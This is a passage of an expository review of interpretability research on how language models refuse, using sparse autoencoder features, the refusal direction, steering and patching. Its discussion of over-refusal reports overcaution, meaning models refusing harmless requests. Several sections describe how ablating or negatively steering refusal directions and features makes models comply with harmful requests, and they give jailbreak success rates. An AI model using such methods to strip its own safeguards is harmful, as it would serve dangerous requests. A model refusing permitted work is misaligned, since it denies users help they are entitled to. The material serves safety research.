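# Refusal circuits traced with sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs

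## Background on refusal, sparse features and interventions

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Chat models refuse because their developers train them to. In a long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. In a shorter second stage, developers reward it for answering most requests helpfully and politely refusing others, such as requests for weapon designs or help with fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some jailbreaks add odd-looking text to the end of the request, while others reword the request to look innocent.

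Models also make the opposite error and refuse harmless requests. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, describe how the two errors reinforce each other: someone publishes a jailbreak, the developer hurries to tighten the filters, and the tighter filters block more harmless questions. Test scores don't show why a model refuses. A model that refuses 98 of 100 harmful prompts may do so because it represents each one as a request for something dangerous, or because each contains a word that was common in its safety training. In the second case, the model will probably fail once the wording changes, which is the main practical reason to look for the internal cause of a refusal. Much of the recent work on this uses sparse features, which are small and often nameable pieces of a model's internal state.

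### The residual stream, attention and MLP layers

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, in two steps:

$$z'^{\,l} = z^{l-1} + \text{Attention}^l(z^{l-1}), \qquad z^l = z'^{\,l} + \text{MLP}^l(z'^{\,l})$$

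Here $z^l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$. Attention moves information between positions through several heads working in parallel. Each head does two separable jobs. It computes how much weight each earlier position gets, and it copies a transformed version of the content at those positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

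Because each part contributes by addition, a researcher can measure how much one part added and subtract that amount. The token position at which the measurement is taken also matters. In a chat model's input, a fixed template adds a few tokens after the user's last word to close the user's turn and open the reply. Many refusal studies take their measurements at these template tokens, where the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. Since refusals often begin with "I", the probability of that token is a quick, rough measure of whether a refusal is coming.

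### The refusal direction

The work on refusal features starts from a result of June 2024. Arditi and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the residual stream over each set, and subtracted:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x)$$

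where $h(x)$ is the activation (the vector) that prompt $x$ produces at a chosen layer and position. Averaging blurs whatever varies from prompt to prompt within a set, and the subtraction cancels what the two sets share, for instance that all the prompts are instructions in English. The recipe gives one candidate for every layer and template position, and a test on held-out prompts picks the best. The winner is the refusal direction.

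If $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length 1, adding it changes $h$ to $h + \alpha \hat r$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removing it changes $h$ to $h - (\hat r^\top h)\,\hat r$, which deletes the component of $h$ along $\hat r$ and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. In all 13 open models that Arditi and colleagues tried, the largest with 72 billion parameters, removing the direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it produced refusals of harmless ones.

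The effect was large when Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, repeated the experiment on three newer or smaller models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. With the direction subtracted, between 80% and 85% of replies to 100 harmful test prompts were not refusals. With it added, at least 97% of replies to 100 harmless prompts were refusals. The method is still commonly used. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it with one change, comparing prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones.

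That change points to an ambiguity in the original. The harmful prompts are mostly the ones the model refuses, so a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts may mix a representation of harm with a representation of refusing. Arditi and colleagues treated their result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later findings that many different directions can control refusal in the same model, and that harmfulness has a separate direction, which can stay present when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report that different kinds of refusal yield different directions, although steering along any of them raises the refusal rate in much the same way.

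*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) sketches refusal in stages. Early and middle layers compute from the prompt whether to refuse. Middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and attention heads spread it across token positions. Later layers read it and, if it is strong enough, produce the text of a refusal. The 2024 experiments bear on the middle stage. The larger gap concerns what computes the direction and what reads it, which Lee and colleagues say "remain poorly understood".

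Cheng and colleagues have since partly explained how later layers read an added refusal direction. They compared runs with and without the direction and scored every connection between components by how much of the difference it carried. The highest-scoring 8% to 11% of connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect. They then froze parts of the model at their values from the unsteered run. Freezing all the attention weights, which kept the direction from changing which positions the heads attend to, reduced the effect by only 8.83% on average. Freezing the content that heads copy reduced it by 64%, and hiding the direction from the MLPs reduced it by 45%. So later layers mostly pass along and transform the direction as content, and it has little effect on which positions they attend to. The researchers added this vector by hand, and an ordinary refusal could travel by somewhat different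 routes.

How models compute refusal is less settled. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that early attention contributes most to distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that late MLPs then write more evidence for refusal on the harmful prompts. This MLP pattern held in all 18 instruction-trained models in the study. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) instead reports that MLPs push towards refusal about equally strongly on any prompt, and that attention supplies the part that depends on content. The two papers use different measures, which may explain some of the conflict, but it would be rash to favour either account.

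Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, asks instead what information the decision to refuse depends on. In OLMo-3-7B, Reblitz-Richardson swapped successively larger slices of the activations that encode moral content between 42 matched pairs of requests. Moral judgments kept responding as the slices grew, while refusal responded to a single harm direction and then levelled off. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral slices. A less direct check on Llama suggested that refusal there draws on broader moral content, so the result may not generalize.

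All of this work describes refusal in terms of layers, heads or single directions built from labelled prompts. It can show that harm affects whether a model refuses, but researchers need smaller units to identify which harm the model represents on a given prompt and what else it represents at the same time.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are poor units for analyzing a language model because a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A likely explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own direction across many neurons. This works as long as only a few of them are present at any moment, because then they seldom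 interfere.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover those directions. It is a separate network, which researchers train on a large sample of a model's activations, and it rewrites each activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Each $i$ indexes a feature, one entry in a large dictionary. The feature's activation $f_i(x)$ is never negative and measures how strongly the feature is present. Its decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it writes. The bias $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is what remains of $x$ after subtracting the other terms. An encoder computes the activations from $x$, and training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the error small while keeping most activations at exactly zero. A dictionary has many more features than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with up to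 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons.

Sparsity makes such a dictionary usable. Because there are more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of decoder vectors add up to the same $x$, and requiring that few features be active narrows these to a small number. Sparsity also keeps the result short enough for a person to read. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a hypothetical example in which an SAE breaks the activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. Transcoders, which attribution graphs depend on, are related to SAEs but approximate what an MLP layer does to its input. After the features are learned, a person, or often another language model, looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a label, so the label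 is a hypothesis about the feature.

The error term is a full vector with no label. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained on a very small model for *Sparse Feature Circuits*, it accounted for 1–15% of the variance in activations. How much it matters for refusal is a question of faithfulness. In experiments, Prakash and colleagues' formula for editing features computes the error before changing a feature, then adds the same error back. Otherwise the edit would also delete everything the dictionary had failed to capture, and any change in behaviour could come from that deletion.

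### Ablation, steering and patching

An SAE gives a list of the features that are active on a prompt. Finding out which of them matter takes an intervention, and a toy case makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose the residual stream had two dimensions, the refusal direction were $(0, 1)$ and the bias were zero. Two features are active. The first has decoder vector $(1, 0)$ and activation 1, the second has decoder vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ and activation 5, and the error is $(0.1, -0.2)$. The activation is then

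$$1\cdot(1, 0) + 5\cdot(0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, -0.2) = (4.1, 3.8)$$

and its component along the refusal direction is 3.8.

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, which is the same as subtracting the activation times the feature's decoder vector. Ablating the second feature subtracts $(3, 4)$ and leaves $(1.1, -0.2)$. The refusal component falls from 3.8 to −0.2, all of which is error. Ablation tests whether the feature was necessary for the model's behavior on this prompt.

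Steering adds a feature or direction while the model runs, or scales it to a chosen value. Unlike ablation, it can test whether increasing a feature causes a behaviour. Researchers also steer downwards, which can go further than removing the feature. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, multiply feature activations by a negative number to test whether the model stops refusing. Feature activations are never negative when the model runs normally, so success shows that the feature's direction can affect refusal, but not that refusal would have failed without the feature.

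Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another prompt. Yeo and colleagues illustrate it with a request for the steps to build a bomb and the same request about a cake. The model's answer to the first begins with "I", to the second with "Here". Marks and colleagues define the effect of a patch, for any component $a$ and any measure $m$ of the output, as

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

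that is, the measure after the swap minus the measure before it. With the bomb request as the clean prompt and the cake request as the source of the patch, $m$ can be the probability of "Here" minus that of "I". Patching asks where the difference between these two prompts matters to the output, and whatever the prompts share drops out. Running the model once for each of many thousands of features would take too long, so most studies use attribution patching, which multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of $m$ (how fast $m$ responds to a small change there) and so estimates every effect at once.

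| Edit to the toy activation | Result | Component along (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4.1, 3.8) | 3.8 |
| Ablate the second feature | (1.1, −0.2) | −0.2 |
| Ablate the first feature | (3.1, 3.8) | 3.8 |
| Remove the refusal direction | (4.1, 0) | 0 |
| Steer the second feature from 5 to 7 | (5.3, 5.4) | 5.4 |
| Patch the second feature from 5 to 0.5 | (1.4, 0.2) | 0.2 |

Removing the refusal direction leaves the first coordinate at 4.1, while ablating the second feature reduces it to 1.1. Real features rarely align exactly with the refusal direction, so ablating one usually changes other components of the activation too.

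The row for the first feature shows that an active feature need not be a cause, since even an activation of 50 would add nothing along $(0, 1)$. (A later layer might turn the first coordinate into refusal, so researchers also check the model's output.) Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found the same gap between activation and effect in real dictionaries. They sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. They scored each feature on how well the words it promotes match the words that activate it, and gave it an output score for how much boosting it makes the model produce the promoted words. Few features scored high on both. One feature was strongly active on the word "primary", yet moderate boosting did nothing useful and strong boosting made the model repeat "school". Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times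 as effective.

A feature active on every harmful prompt may therefore only detect the prompt's subject, without contributing to refusal. But a feature with a low output score may still contribute. Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) notes that the refusal direction usually emerges in those layers. A feature there can have a large effect through later features without itself promoting any particular word.

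What patching tests depends on the direction of the swap. Putting activations from the harmless run into the harmful run tests whether the original activations were necessary for the refusal. The reverse swap tests whether activations from the harmful run are sufficient to produce a refusal. In either direction, an unchanged output does not prove that the patched activations lack the relevant information, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If refusal required two features together, supplying only one would not produce it, although both carry the information. If either feature were enough, the model would still refuse after one was removed, because the other would remain. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, mistakenly infers that the information was elsewhere when a swap of the second kind leaves the output unchanged.

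Patching one place at a time therefore misses effects that depend on combinations. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) quantifies this for an idealised case, in which the output is a cubic polynomial of the patched activations and simple linear maps connect the places. With two places, the polynomial has ten terms, and single patches miss the three (30%) that multiply the two activations together. With five places, they miss 71.4% of the terms.

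## What makes a feature a refusal feature

A refusal feature is one whose activation makes the model more likely to refuse. This effect is hard to measure directly, so papers identify refusal features by one or more of four criteria, and a feature can meet any one of them while failing others.

| Criterion | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| Activity | How much more the feature is active when the model refuses than when it answers |
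| Alignment | How closely the feature's decoder vector points along the refusal direction |
| Attribution | The feature's estimated effect on the first token of the refusal |
| Intervention | How the whole reply changes when the researcher changes the feature |

Joad and colleagues use a simple measure of activity, the difference between two firing rates:

$$s_i = P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{harmful, refused}) - P(f_i > 0 \mid \text{harmless, answered})$$

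They compute it only at the position where the model is about to begin its reply, which leaves out features that are active only earlier, on the words of the request. They then test the high-scoring features by intervention. The usual measure of alignment is the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $r$, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A feature's contribution to the refusal component of the residual stream depends on both its activation and its alignment with the refusal direction. If decoder vectors have length 1, the feature adds $f_i(x)\cos(d_i, r)$. A feature with cosine 0.2 and activation 10 adds 2, while one with cosine 0.8 and activation 1 adds 0.8. A perfectly aligned feature adds nothing if it is inactive on the prompt.

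There is also a general reason why activity can't determine what an intervention will do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves it roughly as follows. Suppose a researcher records a model's activations and outputs on eleven prompts. The activations differ from one another in at most ten independent directions, out of thousands, and steering a feature almost always moves the activation partly outside those ten. A second function from activations to outputs can then agree with the model on all eleven prompts but respond to the steering in the opposite way. Correlations, differences of means and every other score based on the recorded data would be identical for both functions, so none of them can determine even the sign of the steering effect. Gradients can, because they measure how the output responds to small changes that the prompts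 never produced.

In practice, across four pairs of a model and an SAE, gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of cases where there was an effect, while a linear fit of the output to the feature's activation got the sign right in only 17–35%. The fit used only the last token position, so it predicted no change for features active elsewhere, which may be why it scored below 50%. In one example, which the researchers chose afterwards as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. None of the tasks involved refusal, but the proof doesn't depend on the task.

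### Features collected from a single refusal

An early attempt to find refusal features selected candidates that were active during a refusal, then tested each by intervention. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft chat model. They asked the model once how to make a weapon. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then set each of these features in turn to the same high value while the model answered 250 prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark that mixes harmless prompts with harmful ones, many of them disguised.

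All 52 features met the activity criterion, but only nine clearly increased refusal. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the harmful prompts in this sample. Those nine features raised the rate to 60% or more, and one raised it to 97%. Four left it at 58%, and the other 39 lowered it. Most of the decreases were a few points and may be noise in a sample this small, but one feature lowered the rate to 34%. Amplifying that feature made the model discuss Western philosophy whatever the question was.

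Steering every feature at the same strength may have given misleading results for some of them. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares how much steering different features need before the model starts refusing. A feature whose decoder vector lies close to many others needs much less than an isolated one, because steering it affects those nearby features too. A feature that doesn't cause refusal at one strength might therefore do so at a higher one, and when a feature causes refusal easily, part of the effect may come from its neighbours.

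O'Brien and colleagues took the most effective feature and measured what it did at two strengths:

| Measure | No steering | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of jailbreaks spread over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
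| Accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature came from one refusal about one kind of weapon, but steering with it increased refusal across many kinds of harm. It also made the model much worse at unrelated tasks. The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. The model answered the questions incorrectly, and on the multiple-choice test it picked option C far more often than the others. The SAE's reconstructions did not cause the drop, since running the model on them without steering left MMLU at 66.5% and GSM8K at 85.7%.

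Amplifying the philosophy feature could do even more damage to benchmark scores, so the loss probably comes from forcing a single feature to a high value rather than from anything specific to safety. The strength of the steering also matters a good deal. When the researchers raised two refusal features together by a smaller amount, jailbreaks that append optimized text succeeded 13.0% of the time instead of 53.8%, while MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose slightly. A repeat on Llama-3.1-8B showed the same trade-off at higher strengths. A simpler defence, a written instruction to be careful, reduced the success of multi-turn jailbreaks to 29.4% with almost no loss on the benchmarks, although the model then refused more harmless prompts.

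As with other steering results, meeting the intervention criterion doesn't show that the feature affects refusals without steering. In a separate test, O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the feature's value on each prompt instead of setting it to a constant. A factor of 100 only slightly increased refusals of harmless prompts, and larger changes required factors of 250 to 1,000. A feature may therefore meet the criterion only when raised far above its usual level.

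In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the method on two instruction-trained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They wrote one harmful request and a refusal to it, kept the features active on at least five tokens of the refusal, and chose the feature that steered best. They used the refusal direction to choose the layer, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had taken the layer that their SAE reconstructed best.

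On XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful, steering raised the larger model's refusals of harmful prompts from 68.5% to 95.0%, but also raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 3.2% to 51.6%. The smaller model's refusals of harmful prompts rose less, from 59.5% to 76.0%, and it refused fewer harmless prompts (9.6%). On WildGuard, the larger model's refusal rate rose only from 40.5% to 54.9%, so the feature worked better on some kinds of prompts than on others. He et al. measured only refusal in this case study, so it is unclear whether Qwen3 lost general ability as Phi-3 Mini had.

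In a control experiment, He and colleagues steered the larger model with a random feature instead of the one they had selected. The refusal rate on a third set of harmful prompts fell from the normal 76.0% to 1.2%. They conclude that the steering disrupted the model indiscriminately, so the drop doesn't show that the random feature causes compliance. Their score counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", so nonsense counts as not refusing. The selected feature showed the same problem at high strengths, where refusals of harmful prompts first rose and then fell to nearly zero.

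An increase in refusals after an intervention is therefore stronger evidence than a decrease. A damaged model will rarely produce a fluent refusal by accident, so an increase that random features don't cause is fairly convincing. A decrease is much easier to produce, so it means little unless someone checks that the replies still make sense. Averages can also hide variation between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that the effect of steering changes with the input and is sometimes the opposite of what the researcher intended.

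### Features that point along the refusal direction

Alignment looks like a safer starting point than activity, because researchers already know that adding or removing the refusal direction changes a model's behavior. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) split the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into two components and took the 250 features most aligned with each. It set these features to their average level in the category of prompts that their component represents, then tested the model on 50 harmless questions. The model refused 8 questions with one set of features and 7 with the other, while random features of matched size caused no refusals in 150 attempts. Aligned features are clearly better than chance, but even with 250 of them at realistic levels, the model still answered most of the questions.

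One reason may be that most of what aligns with the refusal direction is style. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposes the direction with a dictionary of 32,768 features, ranking them by alignment and by how much more active they are on refusals than on wrong answers. This yields seven features for tone and phrasing, including hedging, official-sounding deference, polite verbs and apology. The hedging feature distinguishes refusals best, but only the feature for the usual opening words produces the opening token that carries the causal effect. The paper compares refusals with wrong answers, so a direction built from harmful and harmless prompts might decompose differently.

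### Comparing ways to select features

Yeo and colleagues compared the criteria on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method picked the features whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Another picked the features best aligned with the refusal direction, searching all layers at once. A third used attribution to the first token. Their own method kept only a few well-aligned features from each layer and then ranked those by attribution.

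To compute attribution, the researchers compared two states, one leading to refusal and one to compliance. Swapping activations between two prompts works only if the prompts have similar lengths, so the researchers ran the same harmful prompt with and without the refusal direction and treated the run without it as the compliant one. They also averaged the gradient over ten points between the two states, which gives a better estimate than a single gradient when the model's response is nonlinear.

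The researchers then tested each selection of features by pushing their values negative on 300 harmful prompts from three benchmarks and using a classifier to judge whether the model had carried out the request. They chose this classifier over phrase matching and over another safety classifier that often marked nonsense as harmful. They treated removing the whole refusal direction as the upper bound. In a second test, they raised the features on 100 harmless instructions and counted refusals.

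The combined method identified small sets of features that strongly affected refusal in both models. Alignment alone worked on Llama but failed on Gemma, probably because it selected too many features from around the layer that supplied the refusal direction. Attribution alone did poorly, especially on Gemma, where its top features often concerned creativity or programming syntax and had no apparent connection to harm or refusal.

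Features chosen by activity caused the most damage, reducing GSM8K accuracy on Gemma from 62.2% to 23.2%, compared with 60.1% for the combined method. On Llama the differences were smaller and sometimes reversed. The combined method lowered the score on ARC, a science test, by 4.1 points, slightly more than any other method did. Its advantage is therefore clearer for finding features that control refusal than for avoiding side effects. The researchers also derived the features for each prompt from that same prompt. This allowed a fair comparison of the selection methods, but it doesn't show that a set found on some prompts would work on new ones.

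Attribution to a single token works poorly because the first token is an unreliable proxy for refusal. Any feature that shifts the balance between "I" and the token that opens the compliant run gets credit. If compliance would begin with a code block, for example, a feature for programming syntax affects the difference even though it has nothing to do with whether the model complies. This may be why such features ranked so highly. "I" is also ambiguous, because it can begin both "I can help with that" and "I cannot help with that".

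A refusal also spans many tokens, and the model computes each one afresh. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "I" and the reply starts with "Unfortunately" instead. The attribution score would show a large effect, but the user would still get a refusal. A feature with little effect on the first token may also help to keep the model refusing in the second sentence, and attribution to the first token would not detect it.

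Restricting the search to features aligned with the refusal direction helps because it uses information beyond the first token. Changing that direction changes entire replies, so features that write along it are better candidates than features that only favour one opening word over another. Attribution then removes the aligned features that have little effect for the prompt in question. Choosing candidates separately in each layer also matters because it keeps earlier features that affect refusal only through later ones, such as the harm features that respond to the subject of a request.

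The restriction has drawbacks, which Yeo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Its success depends on how good the refusal direction is, and they suspect that the alignment may not hold for requests the model is especially reluctant to answer. In a test on seven categories of harm, the intervention worked least well on the two they describe as extreme. If several directions control refusal, as other work suggests, a search near one of them may miss features that act through the others. It may also miss features that contribute by passing information about the request to later layers without writing along the direction themselves. The selected features also resemble the refusal direction partly because the method searches only near it.

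The features that Yeo and colleagues classed as refusal features had an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the refusal direction, and those they classed as harm features had 0.19. Both averages are low, and they are so close that alignment could hardly separate the two groups. The researchers instead separated them by whether a feature appeared for every category of harm or only some, and then checked the groups by intervention.

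Activity is a weak guide for individual neurons as well as SAE features. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) audits ways of choosing neurons to switch off so that a model refuses more harmful requests. Switching off neurons chosen by attribution increased refusals, mainly for hate and crime. Switching off neurons chosen by average activation reduced refusals, from 48.8% to 12.4% for hateful requests, apparently because the model needed some of those neurons to refuse. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a feature's influence in a graph of linked features was a better guide to its causal effect in Gemma-3-1B than its activation.

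### Labels and the texts behind them

A label such as "refusing harmful requests" isn't enough to show that a feature is a refusal feature. Automatic labels are based on the texts in the researchers' sample that activate the feature most, so they can be wrong about what activates it. Even a correct label describes only when the feature is active and doesn't establish how it affects the output.

An appendix to *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), a collection of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, gives a clear example of a misleading label. The team returned to features from its study of how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model refuses a request about bombs. Some features looked specific to making bombs because the public dataset behind their displays contained too narrow a range of examples. The researchers wrote more varied prompts and measured activation as a percentage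 of the highest value in the original display.

One feature evidently responds to bombs in almost any form, including some that have nothing to do with weapons. It reached 89.3% on a plain request for bomb-making instructions, but 114.9% on a username that contained the word "bomb", 113.5% on a question about the word's meaning in slang, and 111.6% on a request for a meme about the bomb emoji. It also reached 96.3% on two emoji with no words and 90.2% on the first line of a computer program that defined a "Bomb".

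A second feature, which the researchers placed among those for harmful requests, was harder to label. It reached 78.8% on a direct question about making a bomb, 78.2% on a question about the contents of a notorious manual, and 88.5% on a search for the manual's file name. It also reached 67.6% on a question about chemical weapons. The broader label "harmful requests" is therefore more plausible here than "making bombs", though it took handwritten prompts to show this.

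The difference matters when someone uses labels to explain a refusal. If the first feature meant "making bombs", its activity would suggest that the model had understood what the user wanted to do, whereas activity in a feature that means "bomb" is also consistent with a question about slang. Readers can't tell which meaning is right from the top examples unless these include prompts that separate the two, so Anthropic recommends asking what kinds of text might be missing and testing new examples by hand.

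A relevant feature can also have a label that doesn't mention refusal. One of the Llama features that Yeo and colleagues classed as a refusal feature has an automatic label about advertising and promotional content. Anyone searching a list of labels for "refusal" would have passed over it. Several others have labels about caution or the need for approval, which are more clearly related to refusal but would still have been easy to miss. Yeo and colleagues therefore established a feature's effect by intervention before reading its label.

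## Harm features and how they drive refusal features

On the usual account, the model first represents what is harmful about a request, and this representation activates refusal features. The account combines three claims: models have features for particular harms, such as fraud or violence; these harm features are distinct from refusal features; and changing a harm feature in an earlier layer changes the refusal features in later ones.

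Some of these claims could be true and others false. A model might have a fraud feature that plays no part in refusing to help with fraud. Or one feature might both detect fraud and promote refusal, without a separate refusal feature in between. If all the claims are true, a refusal can fail either because the harm features stay inactive or because they are active but don't activate the refusal features.

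### Finding and naming features for particular harms

Harmful subjects are rare in ordinary text, so an SAE may learn only a few broad features for them, and explaining every feature in a large dictionary to find those few is expensive. Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Safe-SAIL*. Before explaining any features, they score SAEs on how well each is likely to separate safety-related concepts and continue with the promising ones. They check explanations by simulation, in which a language model reads a feature's explanation and predicts where the feature will be active. An explanation is better when these predictions are closer to the real activations. Running the simulation on segments of text helped reduce the cost of interpretation by 55%.

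The result is a catalogue of 1,758 explained features in four domains: pornography, politics, violence and terror. It is strong evidence that features for particular harmful subjects exist. However, politics is more a sensitive subject than a harmful one, so the catalogue also reflects a choice about what to look for. A feature for a harmful subject doesn't necessarily track harmful requests either, as Anthropic's bomb feature showed.

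For each harm feature, Yeo and colleagues looked for the word in actual requests where the feature had the largest estimated effect on refusal, excluding template tokens. For a feature labelled as risky behavior, that word was "overdosing", and they report that labels and words often matched this well.

### Working backwards from the refusal direction

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* starts from the refusal direction and asks which earlier features could increase it. Lee and colleagues took the refusal direction of Gemma-2-2B at layer 15 and measured the component of the residual stream along it at the last template token. They then computed how this component would respond to small changes at layer 5, at every token of the prompt:

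$$R = \hat r^\top h^{15}_{\text{last}}, \qquad g_i = \sum_t d_i^\top \, \nabla_{h^{5}_t} R$$

Here $h^{5}_t$ is the residual stream after layer 5 at token $t$, and $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$. A large positive score $g_i$ means that adding a small amount of feature $i$ at layer 5 would push the model towards refusal.

The researchers applied this to three harmless requests, written to be close to the point where Gemma starts refusing. Gemma answered all three. The researchers then steered with high-scoring features, usually adding each at its highest recorded activation. They steered only at the prompt tokens, to change how the model represented the request without directly changing what it wrote.

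| Request | Feature added | What the refusal cited |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content | Sexually explicit content |
| The same | Domination | Hugging without consent as assault |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | Infectious disease | A potentially dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scams | Scamming people |
| The same | Hiding | Concealing where money came from |

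The features with the most negative scores on the hugging request included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, so the score seems to separate suspicious readings of a hug from innocent ones. Randomly chosen features had less effect on the refusal component.

These experiments show that harm features can cause a refusal, but like other steering results, they don't show that this happens in normal use. The score doesn't include how active a feature is on the prompt, so the "sexual content" feature may have been inactive on the hugging request until the researchers added it. The researchers avoided requests that Gemma already refuses because they expected gradients to reveal little about them. Once the refusal component is high, a small change upstream may hardly affect it.

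The results may also depend on the choice of prompts, which Arditi, one of the three researchers, called "very cherry-picked" in a comment under the post. He thinks the method works for requests where a small conceptual change is enough to make the model refuse, but that even then it is sensitive to phrasing. For other requests, he thinks the features are harder to interpret. The choice of layer 5 was arbitrary.

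The match between the added feature and the stated reason is striking, but another commenter pointed out that models often seem to write a justification after the refusal is already determined. The wording of a refusal is therefore at best circumstantial evidence of its cause, and the gradients are more direct evidence. Arditi agreed that the stated reason often has little to do with the real cause, but replied that here the reasons did correspond to the features.

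That reply doesn't settle the question, because the reasons would probably match the added feature either way. Adding a feature for sexual content at every token of the request makes the subject available to all later layers, so the model could mention it in an explanation whatever caused the refusal. When the researchers added the refusal direction instead of a harm feature, Gemma still gave reasons, citing consent and cultural differences for the hug, and manipulation and pressure for the payment. A cleaner test would add the harm feature while holding the refusal component at its normal level. If the model then mentioned sexual content but no longer refused, the feature would have affected the decision through the refusal direction, and the wording separately.

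### Separating harm features from refusal features

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of early features on one direction, so their work can't show which later features the early ones affect. Yeo and colleagues tried to identify both sets of features. They started with CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, and kept the seven categories that the models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, economic harm and physical harm. For each category, they selected 20 features with their combined method, which ranks well-aligned features by attribution. Seven features were on every category's list for Gemma-2-2B, and ten were for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers classed these shared features as refusal features, since what refusals of different kinds of harm have in common is probably refusal itself. They classed the rest of each list as harm features for that category.

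To test the division, they steered one group while holding the other at its original values, and measured how often the model complied. As expected, steering the shared features produced far more compliance than steering the harm features of a different category. Surprisingly, it also produced more compliance than steering the harm features of the category being tested. In Llama, steering the harm features alone had little effect.

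Because the refusal features stayed at their original values, harm features could not influence the reply through them. If that were their only route, steering the harm features should have little effect, as happened in Llama. Steering them had more effect in Gemma, so some of their influence must take another route. Yeo and colleagues suspect that Gemma's harm features, which can also be active at the final template tokens, affect refusal directly. If so, harm and refusal features are less distinct in Gemma than in Llama.

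A second experiment let the refusal features vary and measured them. The researchers pushed the harm features negative and computed the suppression rate, the share of the refusal features' activation that disappeared:

$$\Delta A = \frac{A(F_R) - A(F_R \mid do(F_H))}{A(F_R)}$$

where $F_R$ stands for the refusal features, $F_H$ for the harm features and $A$ for activation. They measured it at the template tokens, where the refusal features are most active. As a control they did the same to random sets of features, 100 times as large.

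| Measure, averaged over the seven categories | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features, harm features steered | 0.48 | 0.51 |
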